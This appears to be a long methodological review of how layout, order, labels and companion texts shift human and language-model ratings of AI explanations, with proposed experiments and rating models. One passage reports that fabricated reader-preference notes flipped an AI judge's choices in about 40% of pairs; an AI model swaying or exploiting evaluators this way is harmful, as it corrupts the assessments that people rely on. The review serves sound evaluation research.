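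The gains from a single score are no larger than each figure's margin of error, which is about two points. They also can't show contrast or assimilation, because the same example preceded all four answers. If a poor example had raised every score by one point, the winner would usually have been the same.

### Labels, endorsements and the wording of the scale

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied models that return a choice or a score directly instead of writing text. Three such models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, made 702,000 judgements of humour, helpfulness and summary quality, and the texts they judged did not change.

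In most comparisons of two texts, the first text is also labelled A. The researchers swapped positions and labels separately and found that the judges had different biases. Jev gave a summary a 6.1 percentage point lower probability of being the better one when that summary came first. Position hardly affected Clef Flash, but the label B lowered the probability it gave a joke by 8.6 points and raised the probability it gave a summary by 8.2. An evaluator who only swapped the order of the texts could easily mistake one bias for the other.

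Claims about other people's opinions had larger effects. In one test, a note said that 80% of earlier readers preferred one joke and 20% the other. Reversing the percentages changed Perplexity Decider's choice for 40.4% of pairs, whereas repeating an identical request changed it for only 0.08%. Favourable reader feedback also raised the scores of single texts for every judge and task, compared with unfavourable feedback, by about 0.1 to 0.85 points when converted to a scale from 1 to 5. Because the judges saw no other text in these cases, this is assimilation to an opinion rather than to a companion text.

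Changing the scale moved scores but produced neither contrast nor assimilation. When the scale had seven described levels instead of four, Jev's humour scores fell by the equivalent of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Its relevance scores for summaries rose by 0.23 points with three levels instead of five. The order of the texts hardly changed. Rank correlations between old and new scores were at least 0.96 for Jev, but as low as 0.90 for Clef Flash's relevance scores. The descriptions changed along with the number of levels, so either could have caused the shifts.

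### Why people still need their own test

None of these studies asked judges to rate explanations of an AI system's output. Such a study would be cheap to run, but it would show how a particular model's scores shift, not how people's do. Mistral moved towards its peers and Gemma moved away, so a researcher could support either prediction about people by choosing the model that matches it.

The models' ratings only partly match the human results that exist for similar tasks. Marks and Vollberg note that people, like their models, can judge options differently when they see them together. But people in an earlier experiment rated wins and losses as about equally intense, while eight of the nine chat models rated isolated wins as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash placed large wins at the top of the scale and equally large losses only halfway to the bottom. The comparison is loose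 because the human figures come from other studies, whose participants did not do the same tasks in the same three layouts.

Agreement on ordinary scores is not enough to justify the substitution. Xie and Alanwar's judges matched human labels about equally well in both layouts, but many of their individual decisions changed between layouts. It also matters which people the judge agrees with. In Agrawal and Mamidi's study, Jev's scores for summaries had a correlation of 0.60 with experts' ratings and 0.06 with crowd workers'. To use a model's context effects as a guide to human ones, a researcher would need to have people from the intended audience rate the same explanations in the same layouts, then compare the size and direction of their shifts with the model's.

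## Whether separate or joint ratings better reflect quality

When separate and joint ratings rank two explanations differently, an evaluator must decide which ranking to trust. Some researchers trust joint ratings because a second explanation gives raters a basis for comparison. Others prefer separate ratings because most users read one explanation at a time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not trust either method by default.

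### Raters who invent their own standard

People who rate a single explanation still compare it with something, so groups that see different explanations may use different standards. The gap between their average ratings may then not reflect any difference in quality.

In 1999 Michael Birnbaum made this point with numbers. One group rated how large the number 9 is, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group rated 221. The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum argued that 9 makes people think of single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 makes them think of three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

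For these two numbers, that explanation turns out to be mostly wrong. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with the original wording and with other response scales:

| Response scale | Average for 9 | Average for 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, first experiment | **6.10** | 4.51 |
| Slider without numbers, first experiment | 2.61 | **3.79** |
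| 1 to 10, second experiment | **6.03** | 4.31 |
| 1 to 1,000, second experiment (divided by 100) | 0.29 | **2.18** |

On the original scale, more than half of the people who saw 9 rated it 9. They had apparently confused the number with the rating, which people who saw 221 could not do because the scale stopped at 10.

But Birnbaum's general warning still holds. Separate groups using the slider rated 9 larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The extra zeros probably bring three-digit numbers to mind, and the minus sign negative numbers. An explanation's length could bring a standard to mind in the same way, so that raters forgive a short one for what it leaves out.

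Almost no one who saw −2 and 2 together would call −2 larger, so here joint evaluation would give the right answer and separate evaluation the wrong one. Joint evaluation can also help when one explanation contains a checkable fact that the other lacks, much as translators working side by side with two versions noticed errors they had missed when they saw one at a time. When two explanations differ only in style, it is less clear what joint evaluation gets right.

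### Differences that users may never notice

Someone who asks an AI system for a reason usually sees only that system's explanation. If raters prefer B to A only after seeing both, their preference may depend on a difference that no user would notice.

In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people often choose by comparing options but then experience only the one they chose. Comparing options leads them to overestimate how much small differences will matter later. In one experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems and rated their happiness from 1 to 9. Some rated four sales figures together, and the others rated only one. The last column is calculated from range-frequency theory, which predicts evenly spaced ratings for four evenly spaced values.

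| Copies sold | One figure seen | All four seen | Predicted for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.18 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 7.14 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| 160 | 7.57 | 6.26 | 6.33 |
| 240 | 7.86 | 8.54 | 9.00 |

Students who saw a single sales figure were about equally happy with 80 copies and 240, while those who saw all four figures rated the two more than five points apart. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see one value can tell whether it is good or bad but not how good, so comparison exaggerates differences of degree. It did not exaggerate the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies. When the researchers replaced sales with letter grades, which students can easily judge alone, the separate and joint ratings were nearly the same.

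The joint ratings are also close to the range-frequency prediction, so the students may have spread their answers over the scale rather than mispredicted their happiness. A better test compares people's choices, which use no scale, with how they feel afterwards.

Hsee and Zhang ran such a test with 243 students in China. The two options were to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students compared the options and chose for others, who they knew would never hear of the alternative. About 65% picked the failure and the bigger chocolate. But among students who received just one option, those with the success and the smaller chocolate were much happier (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4). The choosers had expected the bigger chocolate to give 2.2 points more happiness than the smaller one, but it gave no more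 happiness than the smaller one did.

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) tried to replicate two of the experiments with 824 participants. The poem-book result held up, but the result of a second experiment, about working through lists of pleasant or unpleasant words, did not. Unfortunately, the poem-book experiment involved only imagined sales, and scale use is a serious rival explanation for its result. The replication did not cover the chocolate experiment.

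Distinction bias may still matter for explanations, because people often read them quickly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI system's suggestion and let them revise their answers. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. When the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, 87% of those who saw it did not follow the instruction.

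They had little reason to read that explanation closely, since the system had agreed with their first answer. Participants generally took almost twice as long when the system disagreed. Even so, a rater who goes back and forth between two explanations reads them much more carefully than many users would.

### The argument that neither is privileged

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that joint evaluation isn't necessarily better, even though it offers more information. In separate evaluation, people can miss an important feature because they can't judge it without a comparison, while in joint evaluation they can give too much weight to a feature that hardly matters because it is easy to compare.

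*On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reproduces an example from Sunstein about two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People rate the candidate with the clean record higher in separate evaluation but prefer the other in joint evaluation. The reversal doesn't show which judgement is mistaken, because that depends on how much the extra jobs and the conviction ought to count.

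Sunstein adds that a seller can manipulate people in either layout. In separate evaluation, the seller shows off a good feature that people can judge and describes a weak one in terms they can't judge. In joint evaluation, the seller makes it easy to compare products on something that sounds important. A developer who expected a side-by-side test could do this by adding technical detail to every explanation. People who compared explanations still found irrelevant neuroscience appealing, and a more assertive tone changed language models' choices more often than their scores.

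Sunstein argues that the best approach depends on the goal. He thinks it would sometimes be much better to judge against the full range of relevant options and features, which he calls global evaluation, than to use separate or joint ratings, but this is often not feasible. His position fits the evidence best, but evaluators can't use it to choose an approach until they have a clear goal and some way to measure it.

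Hsee and Zhang make a similar concession. They advise people to choose in the evaluation mode in which they will experience the result. Someone buying a dress for a party where guests will compare outfits should therefore compare dresses in the shop. But they also say a college admissions officer should compare applicants, because the aim is to find academic potential, not to enjoy an experience. Evaluators of explanations often have a goal closer to the admissions officer's than to the shopper's.

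### What readers can do with an explanation

If the goal is usefulness, evaluators can measure what people achieve with an explanation instead of asking what they think of it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists several such criteria, including whether users can predict the system's behaviour (known as simulatability), detect its errors, make more accurate decisions and rely on it only when they should.

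How often people accept a system's advice is not a good criterion of quality, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would score well on it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were wrong.

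#### Predicting the system

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The improvement measures the effect of the explanations. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input. Any explanation they were given was for the original input.

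The design has several safeguards. The researchers never used explained inputs as test questions, so the explanations could not give away the answers. They also balanced the examples by whether the model was correct, so students could not do well just by solving the task themselves. Students had to answer every question.

The study compared five methods, including one that combined explanations from the other four. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, but these did not clearly help them predict the model's output. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on film reviews and 0.3 on income data, with margins of error above ten points. Two simpler methods produced the clearest gains. LIME, which lists the features that counted most, added 11.3 points on the income data, and explanations based on a similar known case added 9.5 in counterfactual simulation. Ratings did not predict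 how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation.

The margins allow for a substantial benefit from the combined explanations, so these results are not strong evidence that the explanations were useless. Two of the 20 tests of improvement in the two main tables were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Most students saw only one method, so they rated it without having compared it with the others. A student who had used all five might have rated them differently.

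#### Catching wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people catch errors. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates each judged a language model's answers to eight difficult exam problems in science and mathematics. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group saw one kind of explanation or none. The figures for wrong answers caught are calculated from the other two columns:

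| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |

Participants rated the one-sided arguments most helpful, but people who read them caught the fewest wrong answers. They rated the full reasoning least helpful, although it tied for the highest accuracy. Part of this mismatch may arise because the helpfulness question was about understanding how the model reached its answer, not judging whether the answer was right.

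The differences are also small for groups of this size. The rate at which people caught wrong answers differed by 11 points between one-sided and two-sided arguments, which is about 1.6 standard errors, and the two-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that the explanations people liked best had no measurable advantage and may have made errors harder to catch.

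#### Other gaps between liking and usefulness

Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected 147 responses to film recommendations. Participants rated each film once with only an explanation and again with full details. The style of explanation with the smallest average error, 0.01 points on a five-point scale, mentioned circumstances such as the weather and the viewer's mood, but participants thought a different style was most effective. The differences between styles were not significant, and large errors in opposite directions can average to nearly zero.

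An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Spillner and colleagues summarise, found that people may dislike designs that help them. Designs that forced people to think, for example by making them answer before seeing the AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

Ratings do track some useful properties of explanations. In the six experiments of *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), paid workers found explanations easier to use when they could complete the task faster, while the results for accuracy were less clear. Finishing quickly also raised their hourly pay, which may have influenced their ratings. Perhaps people can judge how much effort an explanation takes better than whether it led them to the right answer.

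None of these studies asked people to rate the same explanations both separately and together. They show that ratings can fail to reflect how useful an explanation is, but they don't show whether this is more of a problem with separate or joint ratings.

### Two facts that decide the question

Whether to use separate or joint ratings depends partly on how people will see the explanations. Joint ratings suit cases where people will compare explanations, such as when a company is choosing between two systems or a product displays two answers at once. If users will see only one explanation and the evaluator wants to know how satisfied they will be, separate ratings are closer to the real situation.

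An attribute that raters notice only by comparing reasons can still affect a reader who sees just one. Suppose a marathon runner reads the shorter reason about vitamin C, which mentions only the trial that found no benefit. The reason looks complete, so the runner may rate it highly and stop taking the vitamin. The fuller reason includes the passage that reports fewer colds among marathon runners. A rater who sees both reasons can spot this omission, so the joint rating may be a better guide to usefulness.

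If the longer reason instead added an irrelevant fact about white blood cells, comparison would draw attention to a detail that helps nobody. Matching the layout to how people read is therefore good advice for measuring satisfaction, but not necessarily for measuring usefulness.

### Testing both kinds of rating against one outcome

An experiment could settle whether separate or joint ratings better reflect quality for a particular kind of explanation. It would need three groups of people and, say, 100 claims that a fact-checking system has labelled true or false, with half of the labels wrong. Each claim would have two explanations, each from a different system.

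People in one group would each rate a single explanation from 1 to 5. People in another would see both explanations of a claim and rate each on the same scale. People in a third group would read one explanation per claim, always from the same system, and decide whether the label was right instead of giving ratings. They would earn a bonus for accuracy. The readers should be people, since language models that stand in for them can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns.

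For each claim, the researcher would subtract the second explanation's accuracy from the first's, do the same for the separate ratings and for the joint ratings, and test which rating difference correlates better with the accuracy difference across the 100 claims. The size of the rating differences should not count, because joint evaluation may widen them without making them more informative.

Accuracy is a noisy measure. With 50 readers per explanation, the difference between two explanations has a standard error of up to ten percentage points. If the real differences also had a standard deviation of ten points, half of the observed variation would be noise, and a true correlation of 0.6 would look like 0.42. The noise would weaken both correlations by the same factor, so the comparison would still be fair if both rating groups gave the same number of ratings per explanation. The study would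 still need 10,000 judgements from readers, or 1,000 people judging ten claims each.

The researcher should also plan how the two explanations in each pair differ. In some pairs, one explanation would include evidence that the other omits. In others, the only difference would be that one has irrelevant detail or a more confident tone. If Sunstein is right, joint ratings should predict accuracy better than separate ratings for the pairs with missing evidence, and worse for the other pairs. If joint ratings predicted accuracy better for both kinds, that would be good evidence for using them even when users will see only one explanation.

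## Study designs that isolate the effect of presentation

To measure how presentation affects a score, a researcher has to change only the presentation. Most of the text evaluations also changed the raters or the type of response, so their results are hard to interpret. Eight designs help with this problem, and researchers can combine most of them.

### Rating alone or beside a rival

The most direct design has two groups. A computer randomly assigns each rater to see either one explanation of a claim or both. Everyone gets the same instructions and scores on the same scale, so the joint group gives absolute ratings and doesn't have to choose a winner. With the invented scores for the two reasons about vitamin C, the results would look like this:

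| | Alone | Side by side | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 3.3 | 4.2 | +0.9 |
| A's lead over B | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

The shifts for A and B show how much the layout changed each system's scores, and the shift in the lead shows how much it changed the comparison.

The main drawback is that the design needs many raters, because each person in the separate group gives only one score. If these raters went on to score other claims, they would be in a sequential study. The design can also fail if more people quit the joint group, perhaps because they have more to read. Those who remain may be more patient than the separate raters. Researchers also can't tell from a shift alone what caused it. B may have gained because A made it look good or because A helped raters see what B added.

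A cheaper version would have the same people rate an explanation alone and then again beside a rival, but the first rating can influence the second. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which people learned that foreign aid was less than 1% of the US federal budget. The estimated effect of this information on their opinions differed substantially depending on whether they had answered the same question beforehand.

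### Keeping only the first score

In a sequential study, raters score the first explanation before seeing any others. If the researcher randomises which explanation comes first, the first scores can serve as separate ratings. Ho and Min show that this part of the study is equivalent to a between-subjects experiment.

Using only each person's first rating discards most of the data. In the study where 234 people each rated eight explanations of recommendations, a researcher would keep 234 of 1,872 ratings. The method also requires the first item to be chosen at random, which many studies don't do. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed nine legal experts explanations of a bank's automated credit refusals. Every expert started with an explanation of the whole model, then saw two of three types of explanation for the individual decision, in random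 order. The first answers are therefore all about the same type of explanation and can't be used to compare types.

Raters can also compare the first explanation they score with an example in the instructions, so that score is a separate rating only if they have seen no examples or practice items.

The later scores are still useful as a check. Ho and Min suggest comparing the difference between conditions in the first period with the difference in the second. If A leads by 0.2 in the first period and trails by 0.6 in the second, the earlier item has probably affected the later score. But chance can produce such a discrepancy in a small study, and two biases in opposite directions can hide a real one. Practice and fatigue also affect later scores.

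A pause between items may reduce the influence of one rating on the next. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) found that professional markers' scores were pulled less toward the previous score when the interval between ratings was longer. But a pause is unlikely to remove the effect of what another explanation has revealed, because the rater will probably still remember it.

### One target with different companions

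A researcher can test whether companion explanations cause contrast or assimilation by keeping one target explanation fixed and randomly assigning raters to see it beside a weaker, equally good or stronger companion. The target would score lowest beside the stronger companion under contrast and highest under assimilation. The equally good companion shows whether having any companion changes the score.

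Education researchers have used this design for decades. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on exam marking describes a 1975 experiment in which student teachers marked the same two average essays after either five good essays or five poor ones. They gave the average essays lower marks after the good ones. A 1982 study found the same kind of effect with two added control groups, one that marked the target essay alone and one that marked it after essays of mixed quality.

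This design requires many ratings because only the target's scores count, and one target is not enough. In some of these experiments, scores shifted more for average essays than for very good or very poor ones, so a single mediocre explanation could make the problem look worse than it is for a whole system. The researcher also has to know which companion explanations are weak or strong without relying on ratings that are themselves subject to context effects. One way is to create the companions by deleting a fact from the target or adding one to it.

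A strong explanation shown beside the target can lower the target's score by setting a higher standard or by revealing what the target leaves out. Adding a condition that pairs the target with an equally strong explanation of a different claim would help to separate these effects, because that explanation still sets a high standard but doesn't reveal what the target leaves out. If the target's score drops only beside the explanation of the same claim, the missing information is probably the cause.

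The direction of the effect may also depend on the raters. Most of the essay experiments used inexperienced markers and found contrast, but *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found assimilation in 146,727 scores from 88 qualified markers in a real Chinese exam. So it would be unwise to run this experiment on crowd workers and apply the result to experts.

### The same reference items in every set

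Researchers can also put a few explanations of known quality in every set, such as an empty one, an ordinary one and a very good one. If one group of raters scores these higher than another group, that group is probably more lenient or saw them alongside weaker explanations.

*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) uses a shared calibration set to compare people who judge different languages. If the agreed average for that set is 3.0 and one evaluator's average is 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all of that evaluator's scores. This correction works only if the evaluator is equally lenient about good and bad items and stays that lenient throughout the task. Meadows and Billington report a study in which ten of 16 examiners were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day of marking than on the first. Calibration items should therefore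 recur throughout the task.

Some researchers use reference items for training instead. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants practised on expert-rated answers covering the whole scale from 1 to 5. They could start the main task only after reaching 80% agreement with the experts. This should make raters more alike at the start, but there is little reason to expect it to stop context effects. In a 1984 experiment that Meadows and Billington describe, the effects persisted even though markers had model essays available while they worked.

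Reference items take up ratings that could have gone to the systems. If two of the four explanations in each set are references, half of the ratings go to them. References can also shift the scores of the explanations shown beside them, because a very good reference may reveal what a system's explanation omits. The audio tests showed that including fixed items at both ends of the scale doesn't keep the scores in between steady.

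### Balancing companions, positions and order

To stop one system's explanations from always following those of a strong rival, a researcher can give every system the same positions and the same neighbours equally often. For sequential presentation, the usual tool is a Williams square. Here is one for four systems called P, Q, R and S:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | P | Q | S | R |
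| Rater 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| Rater 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| Rater 4 | S | P | R | Q |

In a balanced Latin square, each system appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others once. The researcher repeats the square with new raters until there are enough scores. A single square can achieve this balance for any even number of systems.

The number of raters recruited seldom fits the squares exactly. *edibble* (2023), a paper about software for planning experiments, describes a study in which 29 people rated ten essays by beginning learners of Japanese. The design used three squares of ten raters each, so one of the 30 orders went unused.

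Balancing order with Williams squares may not be much better than randomizing it. Li and Ding simulated two AI judges choosing the best of six items. For a judge that treated the first position differently, Williams squares raised the rate of correct choices by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points. For a judge with little position bias, they made no detectable difference. The advantage shrinks as the number of items grows. Random order is therefore good enough for most large studies, as long as the researcher draws a new order for each rater.

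In joint evaluation, the researcher balances which systems appear together. Six systems shown three at a time need ten sets, so that each system appears in five sets and with every other system twice. The researcher should also rotate the systems' positions on the screen.

#### What balancing leaves in the scores

Balancing makes the systems' circumstances equal, but it doesn't make them the same as being seen alone. Take the simple contrast model again, in which a score moves away from its companion by 0.3 times the difference in quality. A has a quality of 4.0 and B has 3.8, and the possible companions are worth 4.6 and 2.8:

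| Companions | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always beside 4.6, B always beside 2.8 | 3.82 | 4.10 | −0.28 |
| Each beside both companions equally often | 4.09 | 3.83 | 0.26 |
| Each always beside 4.6 | 3.82 | 3.56 | 0.26 |

Balancing puts A ahead again. But neither average measures the explanation alone, because replacing the weak companion with the strong one lowers both averages by 0.27. A's lead is also larger than the real difference of 0.20 because contrast exaggerates it.

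Balancing the order of A and B in a sequential study has the same limitation. Suppose half the raters see A first and half see B first. If reading any explanation tires people and lowers the next score by 0.4, each system loses 0.2 on average and the lead is correct. But if seeing B lowers A by 0.4 and seeing A raises B by 0.4, A's average drops by 0.2 and B's rises by 0.2, so the lead is off by 0.4 despite the balanced order. Ho and Min show that counterbalancing cancels the influence of earlier items only when that influence is the same in both directions. Contrast between a good explanation and a poor one raises one score and lowers the other, so counterbalancing does not cancel it.

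Balancing also cannot prevent a reversal that happens because raters care more about completeness when they compare explanations side by side. Every rater in a balanced joint study does this, so the effect occurs in each set.

### Giving one rater all the systems' outputs

A system can also score higher because it got lenient raters or easy inputs. A researcher can remove both advantages by sending all the systems' outputs for an input to the same rater, who sees them one at a time. A strict rater then lowers every system's score for that input, but the differences between systems change much less. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues call this pseudo-side-by-side evaluation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*.

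In one study, professional translators gave nearly 140,000 ratings to translated segments from 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling these ratings under different rules, and checked how often a second simulated study agreed with every significant difference in the first.

For English–German, the rate of agreement was about twice as high when one rater judged all the outputs for a document as when the researchers assigned outputs without restriction. The rate was usually in between when each rater judged the same number of outputs from every system but from different documents. Adjusting for each rater's average and spread helped most in studies that had not grouped the outputs in this way.

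This is good evidence that grouping reduces noise, but it doesn't show that grouping leaves scores free of context effects. In the original collection, the same three translators had rated all the systems' outputs for each document. The simulations only selected from those ratings, so they couldn't change what the translators had seen when they gave them. If contrast had favoured one system, all the simulated studies would have shared that bias and agreed with each other. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could still be biased.

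The workload can also become very large. Each participant in *Response drift across frontier large language models* rated 620 answers, from ten models on 62 questions, which took about 60 hours. By then, raters have a great deal of context. Grouping explanations makes the most sense for producing a repeatable ranking from comparisons, and the least for predicting how satisfied someone will be with a single explanation.

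### Telling raters to score each item independently

The simplest measure is to ask raters to score each text without regard to the others shown with it. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, where one of the paper's authors scored 60 pairs of texts for fluency and relevance. The instructions said that "your score for A should not depend on your score for B" and that the texts appeared side by side only to help keep the 1-to-5 scale calibrated.

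These two instructions are hard to follow together, because a rater who uses text B to decide what a 3 means lets B influence the score for A. The study had no group without the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction worked.

The available evidence suggests that context effects are hard to reduce. Meadows and Billington describe a 1983 experiment with three groups of essay markers. One group was warned about context effects, another was warned and also had to sort the essays into broad categories before rereading and grading them, and the third was told nothing about context. Context affected all three groups about equally. An earlier study found that strict guidelines on how much each feature of an essay should count didn't reduce the effect either.

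Essay markers may differ from people who rate explanations, so the instruction should be tested on explanation raters too. A researcher could give it to a random half of the joint group and see whether that half's scores are closer than the other half's to the scores from separate evaluation. Until someone shows that the instruction works, a study that uses it should still describe its scores as joint ratings.

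### Repeating ratings under unchanged conditions

Scores vary even when the presentation stays the same. To measure this noise, a researcher can collect some of the ratings twice with the same explanations, layout and instructions. A difference in scores between layouts is convincing evidence that layout matters only if it is clearly larger than the difference between repeats.

A rater's scores for the same text can vary widely. Meadows and Billington cite a study at California State University in which readers unknowingly rescored two essays after a year, on a six-point scale. The second score matched the first in only 20% of cases, and in 17% it differed by more than two points. Two essays are a small sample, and standards may have drifted over the year. A shorter interval leaves less time for drift, but raters may remember their first scores and repeat them, which makes the scores look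 more reliable than they are.

The baseline, which shows how much scores vary when the layout stays the same, should match the study's design. If different people rate explanations one at a time and side by side, the baseline has to compare different people too. The researcher can get it without extra ratings by randomly splitting the group that rated explanations one at a time into halves and comparing their scores. If the same raters use both layouts, some of them should instead use the same layout twice.

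### A complete plan for two systems

Suppose a company wants to know whether the layout changes how two fact-checking systems compare. System A gives short reasons, and system B gives fuller ones with caveats. The company would care about a half-point change in A's lead on a 1-to-5 scale.

The plan uses 40 claims, and both systems explain all of them. Each rater judges only one claim. The screen shows the claim, the verdict and either one or two reasons, without the systems' names, and there are no practice items. Raters in the joint conditions can revise both scores until they submit. For each claim, a computer assigns 12 people at random:

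| Condition | Raters per claim | Raters in total | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 160 | 160 |
| B alone | 4 | 160 | 160 |
| Both, with A on the left | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Both, with B on the left | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 12 | 480 | 640 |

For each claim, the researcher calculates A's lead when raters saw the reasons side by side and subtracts A's lead when they saw each reason alone. The average of these 40 differences is the estimated effect of layout on A's lead. Hard and easy claims appear equally often in every condition, so claim difficulty can't favour either layout. The researcher can also compare the ratings from the four people who saw each reason alone to measure how much raters disagree when nothing changes.

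#### Why 40 claims

The number of claims comes from the formula

claims = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4s²/r + t²) / d²

Here d is the change the study should detect, 0.5 points. The standard deviation of different people's scores for the same reason is s, assumed to be 1.0, and r is the number of people who score each reason in each layout, which is 4. The effect of layout will also differ from claim to claim, and t is the standard deviation of that variation, assumed to be 0.5. The term 4s²/r adds up the noise in four averages (A and B, alone and together). The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This gives

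7.84 × (1 + 0.25) / 0.25 = 39.2

which rounds up to 40.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumptions, so the company should run a small pilot first. If s were 1.2, the study would need 53 claims and 636 raters. The calculation also treats the two scores from a joint rater as unrelated. The estimate will be more precise than planned if lenient raters score both reasons high, and less precise if raters push the two scores apart.

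If two people rated each reason in each layout instead of four, the plan would need 71 claims but only 426 raters. Riley and colleagues likewise recommend rating more items once rather than fewer items twice. But in the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding ratings per item helped more than adding items for two of the three measures tested.

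Using many raters also matters, because otherwise a few with unusual tastes can decide the result. Steen and Markert simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements of each, and the chance of detecting a difference fell when fewer people did the judging. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that a common design, with three workers and 100 items, is too small unless the systems differ by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

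#### Extending the plan

If A's lead changes, the company could investigate why by adding two conditions with 160 raters each, for a total of 800. Raters would see A beside an empty reason in one condition and B beside the same empty reason in the other. If A's lead across these two conditions is about the same as when raters see each reason alone, the mere presence of a second reason is probably not the cause. The change would then have more to do with how A and B compare with each other.

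Showing that the order reverses takes a much larger study than detecting a change in the lead, because the leads in both conditions must be significant. Suppose A really leads by 0.25 points in separate evaluation and trails by 0.25 in joint evaluation. The plan has an 80% chance of detecting this half-point change. But if each lead also varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that both leads are significant is only about 20%. Raising that chance to about 80% would take 127 claims and roughly 1,500 raters.

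## Statistical models that estimate quality and context together

A balanced design shows each system's explanations beside similar companions, but the companions still affect the scores. A statistical model can estimate and remove that effect if the study varied the companions in a way that reveals it.

### A rating model with a term for companions

The simplest model treats a score as a sum:

score = quality + leniency + ease + c × (quality − companion's quality) + noise

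The model estimates a quality for each system, a leniency for each rater and an ease for each claim. The fourth term is the contrast formula, which is zero when the rater sees one explanation alone. Suppose explanation A has a quality of 4.0, the rater tends to score 0.3 too high, and the claim is hard, which lowers every score by 0.2. If A appears beside an explanation with a quality of 4.6 and c is 0.3, the model predicts a score of 4.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.18 = 3.92. The model treats any difference between this prediction and the actual score as noise.

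Published models often omit the companion term. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which compares advice on diabetes, includes terms for the source of the answer, the case and the rater. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* also allows raters to differ in which system they favour and items to differ in which system they suit. Leaving the raters out altogether is a serious mistake. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems in which the same three people judged everything. Standard tests that ignored the raters found a significant difference in about 40% of these studies, when the rate should have been 5%.

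Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, did include a companion term: they predicted each score from an independent measure of the item's quality and the score the worker gave the previous item. A positive coefficient for the previous score suggests assimilation or anchoring, and a negative one suggests contrast. Because a lenient worker scores both items high, which would look like assimilation, they first standardised each worker's scores for translations. The coefficient was then 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for those whose work failed the quality checks. For reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the task to 0.015 in the last. When workers judged which of two events happened first, the coefficient was clearly negative.

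### Why one fixed pair is not enough

Suppose every rater sees A and B together, and A leads by 0.32. Under the contrast formula, the observed gap is (1 + 2c) times the real one, so all of these accounts fit the data perfectly:

| Strength of contrast, c | Real gap | Gap side by side |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Recruiting more raters would measure the 0.32 more precisely but would not favour any of the rows.

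To estimate c, researchers can have a second group rate each explanation alone. If A leads by 0.20 in that group, then 0.20 × (1 + 2c) = 0.32, so c = 0.3.

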